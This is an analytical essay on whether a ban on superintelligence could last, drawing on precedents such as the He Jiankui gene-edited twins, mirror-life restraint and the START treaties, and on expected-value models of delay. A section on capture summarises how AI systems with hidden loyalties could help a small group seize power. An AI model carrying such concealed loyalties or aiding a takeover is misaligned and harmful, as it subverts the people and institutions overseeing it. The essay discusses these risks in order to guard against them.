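Editing an embryo's genes offers parents more, since it could spare a child an inherited disease. The change would also pass to that child's descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which biologists developed in 2012, made such editing cheap and quick. Most countries with a policy on this banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and scientific bodies generally agreed that it was far too early to try.

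In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. His experiment later produced a third child. He needed only a small team, and he got past ethical review with the help of forged documents. Several American scientists had learned of his plans or of the pregnancy beforehand. Some urged him not to go ahead, but none spoke out publicly. A norm that relies on colleagues to report a breach, as Miller hopes a stigma against AI would, can fail even when nearly all of them disapprove.

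Scientists around the world quickly condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, his university dismissed him, and at the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not carry out his plan. No one has confirmed another such birth since. So one breach did not destroy the norm, and may even have strengthened it for a time. Because the three edited children did no harm to the rest of the world, governments had a chance to react that they would not have had after a catastrophe.

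Several companies have since begun working openly towards gene-edited babies. Preventive, an American firm, announced about $30 million in funding in 2025. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiles another, Origin Genomics of New York. Its founder, Cathy Tie, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and in September 2026 the company was testing its method on cells. Neither company could simply open a clinic in the United States, because Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration in 2015 from reviewing applications for pregnancies with edited embryos and has repeatedly renewed the bar.

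Investors might never have funded these companies if everyone had regarded editing embryos as wrong in itself. Many scientists had objected mainly that it was not yet safe, which somebody could answer by making it safe. Most Americans who oppose superintelligence in polls attach the same kind of condition. A conditional norm is easier to build, because people can support it for different reasons, but it gives a company a respectable way to work towards what the norm forbids. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already avoid it by testing several embryos and implanting a healthy one. Without this alternative, the pressure to permit editing would probably be much stronger.

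### Mirror life

Restraint on mirror life began before anyone could build it. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a bacterium built entirely from them would be mirror life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, might be able to infect people, animals and plants while largely escaping their immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check would not attack it either. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create one and that funders not support attempts to do so. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. Some of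 them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that work.

Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set the limits on research. Individual mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so hardly anyone wants to ban them all. But some research that is useful for drugs also brings a whole mirror cell closer. In 2022 a Chinese team built a large mirror enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, a basic step in any cell. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would bring researchers much closer to a mirror cell and would also make mirror drugs cheaper to produce.

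So far this restraint has required almost no sacrifice. Few laboratories could contribute to the work, no company sells anything that requires a living mirror cell, and the people with the most expertise asked for the ban. The restraint has not yet been tested by a government that wants the technology, or at a time when a student could order most of the parts. Publishing the warning also revealed to malicious people a weapon they might never have thought of. It was probably still the right choice while the ability to make mirror cells remained so distant, because funders and scientists could hardly avoid a danger they had not heard of.

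Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development at the same stage, before the dangerous system exists. The mirror life case shows that experts can sometimes agree to stop that early. But those experts had very little to lose by stopping, unlike AI companies and their investors, who would lose a great deal.

### Why some restraints lasted longer

The restraints differed in several ways besides cost:

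| Forbidden act | Value to whoever does it | How easily others notice | What it takes | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Very high for a threatened state | A test is obvious; a centrifuge plant is easy to hide | A state programme | Powerful allies |
| Stockpiling chemical weapons | Modest for armies, higher against civilians | Use is obvious; small stocks are easy to hide | Chemists and a plant | Explosives |
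| Developing biological weapons | Uncertain for armies, high for mass murderers | Hard to notice | Skilled biologists | Other weapons |
| Cloning a person | Low | Hard to notice unless the parents tell | A fertility clinic, donors and surrogates | Other fertility treatment |
| Editing an embryo | Moderate for some parents | Hard to notice unless someone tells | A small clinical team | Embryo testing |
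| Creating a mirror bacterium | Low | Hard to notice | Years of work by experts | Mirror molecules made by chemists |

Of the factors considered here, a technology's low value is the one most consistently associated with compliance. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone or a mirror bacterium, and few people had much to gain from either. States broke the nuclear and biological restraints when they thought their security depended on doing so. A norm alone was not enough in those cases, and it took a norm combined with inspections, alliances, sanctions and occasional air strikes to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

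Good alternatives also made restraint easier. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, but both had American protection, so they gave up less by abstaining. Aligned or narrow AI might similarly make it easier for countries to forgo more dangerous systems. But it would have to be nearly as useful as the forbidden systems, and superintelligence is attractive because it would outperform everything else.

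Restraint seems to depend less on whether others can detect a breach than one might expect. A human clone or a gene-edited baby would be easy to hide, but hardly anyone has tried to make one. Where the incentive was strong, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme, secrecy made cheating easier. On this evidence, inspection matters most for the technologies people most want, which certainly include advanced AI.

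None of the six acts has become as cheap as training a forbidden AI model might become. A $20 million enrichment plant, a fertility clinic and a laboratory full of biologists all still require an organisation. This history gives some reason to expect restraint can survive when the cost falls from a superpower's budget to a small country's, or from a leading institute's to an ordinary clinic's. It includes no example of people refraining from using a valuable and dangerous technology that any household could afford.

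### How much a few decades can prove

A record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the hazard rate had been 1 per cent a year throughout, the chance of such a record would be

0.99^81 ≈ 44 per cent

so the record fits comfortably with a restraint that lasts a century on average. Even at 3.6 per cent a year, an average of 28 years, the chance would be about 5 per cent. For human cloning, where the record goes back only to the announcement of Dolly in 1997, the same 5 per cent test rules out only rates above about 10 per cent a year. These calculations treat the hazard as constant, which it surely was not, since it was probably much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years. But no method could turn a few decades of experience into confidence about several centuries.

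The record also includes only discovered breaches. The Soviet programme stayed officially secret for two decades while employing tens of thousands of people. A cloned child would look like any other child, and a country that enriched uranium in a cafeteria-sized plant might never test a bomb. The true number of failures may therefore exceed the known number, probably by the most for acts that need the fewest people.

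None of these technologies offered the general economic gain that AI does. Nuclear energy comes closest, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to separate its profitable use from its dangerous one by promising help with civil nuclear power to states that gave up the bomb. The separation has never been complete, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and Iran used its right to make fuel to come close to making bomb material. Separation would be harder still with general-purpose AI, because the ability to do almost any intellectual task better than a person is both what makes a system worth buying and what a ban would have to forbid.

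## Whether durable restraint needs concentrated power

The states that enforced earlier restraints could exempt themselves, as the five recognised nuclear powers did. Because a permanent ban on superintelligence could not exempt anyone, some people conclude that it would need an authority above every government.

If one builder is enough to defeat restraint, someone must be able to stop every actor capable of building dangerous AI, including the most powerful states. Only an authority stronger than all of them could do this, and it would have to last as long as the danger, because a single lapse could be fatal.

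### The singleton

Such an authority would be close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave people free to pursue very different goals. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because political organisation has grown from bands to city-states, nation states and international organisations. But large political units also break up, which is partly why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

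If the only goal were to prevent devastation, Bostrom would in theory settle for a single dominant superpower, even if it used some illegitimate means.

The argument for a single authority has a gap, because every actor can have somebody able to stop it without one body being able to stop them all. Two rivals may each be able to stop the other, and a hundred states may be able to stop any one member without a central command. Either group could still abandon the ban together, but a single authority could abandon it too. In the weakest-link model, a single authority leaves only one actor able to proceed. If that actor has a 0.1 per cent chance of proceeding each year, restraint has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

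Bostrom also defines a singleton so broadly that a moral code would count as one if everyone adopted it, it enforced itself and it coordinated the whole world's behaviour. Nearly any arrangement that restrained everyone for ever would therefore qualify, so the claim that lasting restraint needs a singleton is almost true by definition and does not show that a few people must hold the power.

### Capture

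Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, its rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

An authority that enforced a ban on AI would be especially worth capturing, because it would control most advanced chips and have inspectors everywhere. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a small group seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Developers could also hide secret loyalties in systems that governments and armies later adopt, or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing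 models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones. A ban would keep such systems away from companies but would do little to protect against an enforcer that secretly kept one.

The takeover might be gradual rather than an obvious coup. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* describes a leader who takes a series of ambiguous steps, each of which most people find safer to accept than to resist. It also warns against being reassured by the stability of rich democracies, because there are few independent historical cases. Argentina was among the richest countries in the world before its long run of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973.

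### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Even an honest authority could ban too much or too little. Bostrom lists several ways a world of separate states limits the damage from one state's mistakes. Rivals may overtake that state or intervene, its people may leave, foreign inventions may reach it, and the success of other societies may inspire reform. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies.

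A ban on AI could outlive its justification. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes short moratoriums, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, from those that become indefinite bans. It argues that an indefinite AI pause would probably do more harm than good. If independent states disagreed about whether alignment had been solved, one of them could go ahead and show that the others were too cautious. But a state could also go ahead when the others were right, which could end a ban that was still needed.

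### Stable totalitarianism and lock-in

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses the possibility of an extremely long-lasting global totalitarian regime. It draws on the economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which asks why past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao's death. In a 2005 Econlib post summarising the chapter, Caplan writes that a totalitarian state must solve the problem of succession. As long as free countries exist, the state must either expose its future leaders to their influence or fall behind those countries. A world government would have no such rivals, so he considers movement towards one the great political danger.

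In a later post on Econlib (2008), he quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. In the chapter he raises this to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he relies on rival states as a safeguard. He especially worries that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for world government.

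A reader of the first post replied that a world government would also take away a would-be despot's usual excuse for seizing power, an external enemy. But an authority that enforced an AI ban could still point to an enemy, since somebody might always be building a forbidden system in secret.

Advanced AI could solve the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how an institution might keep the same goals for a very long time. It could store a detailed record of them in many digital copies and correct any errors. AI systems that understood the founders' intentions could apply the goals to new situations. These systems would not age, and the institution could compare them with stored originals to check whether their values had drifted. Backups in distant places would protect the institution from disasters. If most of the world's economic and military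 powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions or even trillions of years.

Their conclusion is about what is possible, and it assumes that someone can build AGI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* acknowledges that little work supports the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. The blog's author had relied on that idea in his argument for the importance of this century, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

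### An enforcer that needs the AI it forbids

The most durable enforcer anyone has described would therefore run on AGI. Without AGI, the enforcer would be a human institution, and human institutions change their positions over time. Even the Catholic Church, which has lasted nearly two thousand years, once condemned lending at interest and now permits it.

An enforcer that used AGI to maintain a ban on AGI would break its own rule. If nobody knew how to align such a system, the enforcer would have built the danger it existed to prevent. If somebody did know, the main reason for a universal ban would be gone, though the enforcer might still want to stop careless developers. The enforcer would then have a monopoly on advanced AI. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, accepts a similar arrangement by giving aligned AI the final say over dangerous powers in about 2040. Bostrom also allows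 for a nuclear version, in which a global authority disarms every state but keeps its own nuclear weapons in case one rearms.

Other countries may not trust whoever holds the forbidden weapon while international control is being set up. In 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere, with punishments that no state could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed.

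The enforcer might avoid the contradiction by using less capable AI. Software can classify video or flag suspicious activity on chips without outperforming people at everything. Such tools could make inspectors much more effective, but they would not stop the inspectors' successors from losing interest in the ban. The enforcer could be very strong for a while and still last no longer than human institutions usually do.

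### Rivals that inspect each other

The START treaties show how far two rivals can restrain themselves with no authority above them. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia each limited themselves to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Each side had a strong reason to look for cheating and could respond by building more weapons.

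The first START treaty survived an extreme change of government. The Soviet Union signed it in July 1991 and ceased to exist that December. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations, and the last three gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil. War did more damage to its successor, New START. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them after invading Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

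The AI version would start with less trust. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, casts doubt on whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not verify or Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Barnett suggests that governments that do not trust chip monitoring could, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would be convincing, but nobody could then use those chips to run existing AI. States might also refuse to open military data centres, or stockpile chips before an agreement began.

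START did not have to survive a century of falling costs. Two countries owned about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and long-range missiles stayed expensive. If hundreds of states and companies could build a forbidden AI system, America and China would have to police all of them as well as each other. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to comply. But two governments would then be deciding what everyone else may build. That would be safer than one government deciding alone, because each could still check the other, but it might make little difference to the rest of the world.

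### Vetoes over the chip supply

Restraint is much easier to keep if building requires everyone's consent. Several countries each control something that the production of leading AI chips requires: American companies design most of the chips, Taiwan makes them, the Netherlands supplies the machines that print them and South Korea supplies much of the memory. Suppose each of the four has a 30 per cent chance of abandoning restraint over some period. If any of them could build the forbidden system alone, the chance that at least one would do so is

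1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 per cent

If all four had to agree, the chance would be

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8 per cent

The second figure assumes that the four decide independently. But three of them depend on the United States for military protection, so it might persuade all three to give way at once.

This arrangement holds up well through elections, because a new government in one capital could not restart production by itself. A war over Taiwan would be a much greater threat, since it could destroy the factories or give one side control of them. The falling cost of AI capability is the greatest threat, because a veto over new chips does not affect the millions already in use, and better methods would eventually make those chips sufficient to develop the restricted capabilities. Countries that could not buy chips would also have a strong reason to build their own supply chain.

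Under Vitalik Buterin's proposal, chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. This would extend the veto to hardware already in use, if manufacturers had built in the controls, but it would also let each body switch off industrial AI worldwide. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of withholding its signature for a bad reason, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one did. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that risk but make the restraint easier to abandon.

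### An authority with one task

Another way to limit power is to create a global body that may do only one thing, such as stop the training of forbidden systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, is a partial precedent. It can report violations but has no army to end them. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. A body able to stop a determined state would need much more force, or allies who would reliably use theirs. A narrow legal mandate would not physically prevent the body from using that force for something else.

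Critics of world government doubt that such mandates hold. An article from the free-market foundation FEE points out that central power has grown greatly in the United States, Canada and Australia, and that constitutional limits routinely give way in a crisis. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns of a global tyranny that nobody could escape. However, the three federations are still democracies, so their history is better evidence that central power expands than that its expansion ends in tyranny.

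Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) draws a closer comparison, with encryption policy. In the 1970s the American government classified encryption as a weapon, then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians so that it could continue spying. An AI authority could similarly use a safety rule to preserve its own advantages. New leaders might interpret the rule more broadly, and a war would give them an excuse.

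Falling costs would widen the authority's powers even if its leaders were scrupulous. It could at first enforce a prohibition by inspecting data centres, but enforcing the same prohibition would eventually require it to search homes.

### The dispute over who sets the pace

In 2026 the argument about who should hold this power was mostly between companies and one national government. When Amodei published his pacing proposal in September, Karpf objected that company leaders should not design the rules for their own industry. He noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei's proposals all benefited the company.

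Karpf directed much of his criticism at the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company. Banks tolerate resident supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argued that an evaluator who worked at Anthropic's offices for a fifth of its employees' pay would eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earned as much as the employees, the money would have to come from people deeply invested in the company. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

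Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they are aligned.
2. An internal team to check that the monitoring works.
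3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump compared the one-page document to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, but Amodei called it only "a start". The document mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

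These controls might catch a dangerous model, but none of them limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may improve it. Each company's board still makes the final decision, so the accord does not satisfy Karpf, who wanted a government able to punish violations. But his solution also depends on a government willing to punish them, and this government had chosen to rely on companies' promises.

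The American government was no more willing to share the decision with other countries. In February, its delegation rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had done so despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. According to Amodei, the two countries had taken a smaller step, a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

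The legal speed limits that Amodei proposed in November would take part of the decision about pace away from AI company leaders like him. A national law would still leave one government in charge of how fast its own companies move, with no power over companies elsewhere.

### Comparing the enforcer with the spread

An enforcer can be dangerous and still be the better choice, depending on how dangerous the alternative is. Let u be the chance that the unrestrained spread of advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Let r be the chance that a system of enforcement leads to lasting tyranny, f the chance that it fails to prevent the spread, and w how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. The expected loss under enforcement is roughly

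w × r + f × u

and without enforcement it is u.

Suppose a single world authority has an r of 25 per cent, Caplan's figure for a world with one country, and an f of 20 per cent. Divided power might have an r of 5 per cent but an f of 50 per cent, because rivals fall out. Apart from Caplan's, these numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on:

| How bad tyranny is | No restraint is best if u is | Divided power is best if u is | A single authority is best if u is |
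|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as the catastrophe | Below 5% | 5% to 33% | Above 33% |
| Equally bad | Below 10% | 10% to 67% | Above 67% |
| Twice as bad | Below 20% | Above 20% | Never |

People have reason to accept a single authority if they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that people could at least survive under a tyranny. They don't if they expect most AI to be manageable, or think a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction. The table leaves out the possibility that unrestrained AI would produce a tyrant, for instance through the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe. Including it would strengthen the case for both kinds of enforcement.

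Falling costs weaken the case for divided power, the middle option between no restraint and a single authority. If cheap AI raised the chance that divided power fails to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, divided power would never be the best option, assuming tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad. No restraint would be best if u were below about 31 per cent, and a single authority would be best above that. People who want to avoid both extremes therefore have the most to gain from keeping the necessary hardware scarce.

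The value of w also depends on whether the enforcer obeys its own ban on AGI. If it does, its leaders will age and their successors may rule less strictly, so a tyranny would probably end as earlier ones did. The ban would probably end with it or soon after.

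## Whether eventual failure makes present restraint pointless

A ban that collapses along with its enforcers may already have lasted for decades. The founders of Mechanize write that people who ban a technology "will only delay the inevitable", and by "only" they imply that the delay is worthless. Even if they are right that restraint on advanced AI is certain to fail some day, that doesn't settle whether it is worth attempting now.

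### The missing premise

Eventual failure would make present restraint pointless only if the outcome were the same whenever and however restraint failed. Hardly anyone accepts such a premise in medicine, where a drug that gives someone ten more good years is worth taking even though every patient eventually dies.

Delaying AI differs from treating a patient in two ways, one that favors restraint and one that counts against it. A patient who gains ten years still dies at the end of them, but the end of restraint need not be a disaster, because researchers may have learned by then how to build the forbidden system safely. However, a heart drug does not usually keep its user from getting something better, whereas people who delay AI may be delaying cures for their own diseases.

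A temporary delay could turn out to be pointless. It would only postpone the disaster if nobody could ever learn to align superintelligence and nothing else changed either, and it would only postpone the benefits if the first superintelligence would be safe anyway. Between these extremes, the value of a delay depends on how people use it.

### What a delay can gain

Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, that 20 years of research would cut this to 10 per cent, and that restraint is certain to end in year 20. The delay still lowers the risk by ten percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves an expected 820 million lives. The certainty that restraint will end does not reduce this benefit, because the calculation already assumes it.

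If the research fails to reduce the 20 per cent risk, the delay only postpones the launch by 20 years. That is a clear gain in the one case in five where an immediate launch would have killed everyone. In the other four, people wait 20 years longer for whatever a safe superintelligence would have given them.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, argues that the value of faster progress depends on what will eventually end humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date whatever people do, slower progress means fewer years at the high standard of living that progress brings. But an invention such as uncontrollable superintelligence might cause the end soon after its discovery. Ord points out that faster progress would then bring the end forward, so delaying progress by a year would gain about a year of life at the present standard of living.

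Humanity also faces other dangers while it waits, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Let b be the chance that one of them destroys humanity during the delay, p₀ the risk from AI without the delay and p₁ the risk after it. The delay improves the overall chance of survival if

(1 − b) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

With p₀ at 20 per cent and p₁ at 10 per cent, b has to be below about 11 per cent, or just under 0.6 per cent a year. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk and was surprised at how easily accepting a few per cent of AI risk could be a rational gamble. Once the risk from AI is that low, further research can reduce it only a little more, while the other dangers continue.

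Restraint might also fail before the work is finished. If it were as fragile as Plan A expects its own deal to be, restraint planned for 20 years would last about 11 years on average. If research lowered the risk from AI by half a percentage point a year, even this shortened restraint would lower it by about 5.6 points, provided its collapse did not leave the world worse off than before.

A delay can also improve the order in which inventions arrive. Ord suggests that people advance some kinds of progress relative to others instead of trying to speed up progress as a whole. Twenty years might be enough to secure hospital computers or develop reliable ways to check what a data centre is doing, and both would still be useful after restraint had failed.

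Finally, restraint might end because somebody finds a lasting solution, such as a proven method of alignment, that makes it unnecessary. If the chance of this were 2 per cent a year, it would be about 33 per cent over 20 years. Anyone who is certain that restraint must fail is therefore also assuming that nobody will find such a solution first.

### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad has studied how much a temporary reduction in existential risk is worth if the danger returns afterwards. Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or would permanently destroy most of its potential. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction.

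Let V be the value of the whole future. Humanity survives the coming century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains that century's value and then faces a future just like the one it faced before, so

V = (1 − r) × (v + V)

Solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

The expected value of the future is only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

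Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

When the risk is higher, people have more of it to prevent this century, but the future they are protecting is also shorter, and these two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

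Thorstad uses this result against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else, including fighting poverty. The result does not show that temporary restraint is worthless, since half a century of life for all of humanity is an enormous amount. In the same model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth N × v, even if the old risk then returns in full.

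Falling costs might make later centuries more dangerous than this one. In the worst case, extinction is certain in the next century, so surviving this one is worth only v, the value of one century. Halving a 20 per cent risk of extinction this century would then gain a tenth of v, or the equivalent of ten years of human existence. That is much less than the gain if humanity could expect to survive longer, but it is still substantial.

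### If the danger later falls for good

The result changes greatly if humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Let the risk be r for N centuries, counting this one, and a much lower rₗ in every century after that. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

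The first term is never more than f × v, the whole gain in the simpler model. The second covers the safe period. Its last factor is the value of a future at the lower risk, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries to reach it. With r at 20 per cent, a cut of one tenth in this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
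|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Without any later fall in risk, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his own formula gives 16.)

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, illustrates this with someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they have a 64 per cent chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on improving their odds. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

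Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon fall. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. He considers several reasons for hope. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Settlements on other planets would do little against a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth.

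Thorstad leaves out the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself might end the danger. He has also conceded in an online discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a short period of danger followed by very low risk can, on many assumptions, make reducing risk now astronomically valuable. People who accept his model can therefore disagree widely about how much restraint is worth, but they can hardly claim that it is worth nothing.

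### Existential security

The lasting safety in Thorstad's second model resembles what Ord calls existential security. In *The Precipice*, he defines this as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum).

A low risk is not enough if it never falls further, and the same is true of the hazard rate of restraint. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving for a million years would be less than 0.005 per cent. The post therefore describes existential security as a state in which the total risk across all time is low.

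Ord proposes a strategy for humanity in three stages. The first is to reach existential security, the second is a "long reflection" in which people consider what kind of future they want, and the third is to work to achieve that future. This strategy gives temporary restraint a purpose other than making the restraint last.

Restraint that might lapse at any time would not provide existential security on its own, since each year would add to the total risk. But it could still help humanity reach existential security. An agreement that collapsed in 2070 would have been a success if existential security arrived in 2060, and might have been close to a failure if it arrived in 2080. Critics who say restraint must eventually fail have not said whether they expect that to happen before or after existential security arrives.

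### The lives that faster progress could save

Delay also has downsides. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that if humanity could spread through the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would lose the potential for about 100 trillion lives, even if those people were ordinary biological humans. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. For someone who wants as much happiness as possible, he calculated, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

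Ord makes a similar point in *The Precipice*. Galaxies move permanently out of humanity's reach every year, but the annual loss is only about one part in five billion of those still reachable. If future people count as much as present ones, a 20-year delay is a very small loss compared with the benefit of reducing existential risk by ten percentage points.

The calculation looks very different if only people who are already alive count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts this standard and compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so an average of 1,400 more years, compared with about 40 now. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately increases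 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 per cent.

Launching later may be better still. Bostrom assumes that people face a constant death rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and that the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate s. The best time to wait is then

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent it is 9.4 years, and with 95 per cent it is 15.5 years. So even by this standard, a delay of a decade or more can be worthwhile if the danger is great and research reduces it at a reasonable speed.

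The 20-year delay that halves the risk from 20 to 10 per cent does badly in Bostrom's model, because the risk falls by only about 3.4 per cent of its value each year and 39 per cent of the people alive today would die while waiting. That share is too high because he assumes, for simplicity, that everyone has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years, or 15 per cent of the present population. The table compares the average years of life left to someone alive today under each assumption, and adds a case in which superintelligence extends lives only modestly.

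| Share who die during the delay | Life expectancy after a safe launch | Launch now | Launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1,400 years | 1,120 | 780 |
| 15% | 1,400 years | 1,120 | 1,090 |
| 39% | 60 years | 48 | 48.5 |
| 15% | 60 years | 48 | 64 |

With the more realistic number of deaths, existing people lose very little from the delay, even if superintelligence would let them live for 1,400 years. If research reduced the risk to 7 per cent instead of 10, waiting would be slightly better. If superintelligence would extend lives by only a couple of decades, waiting would be clearly better.

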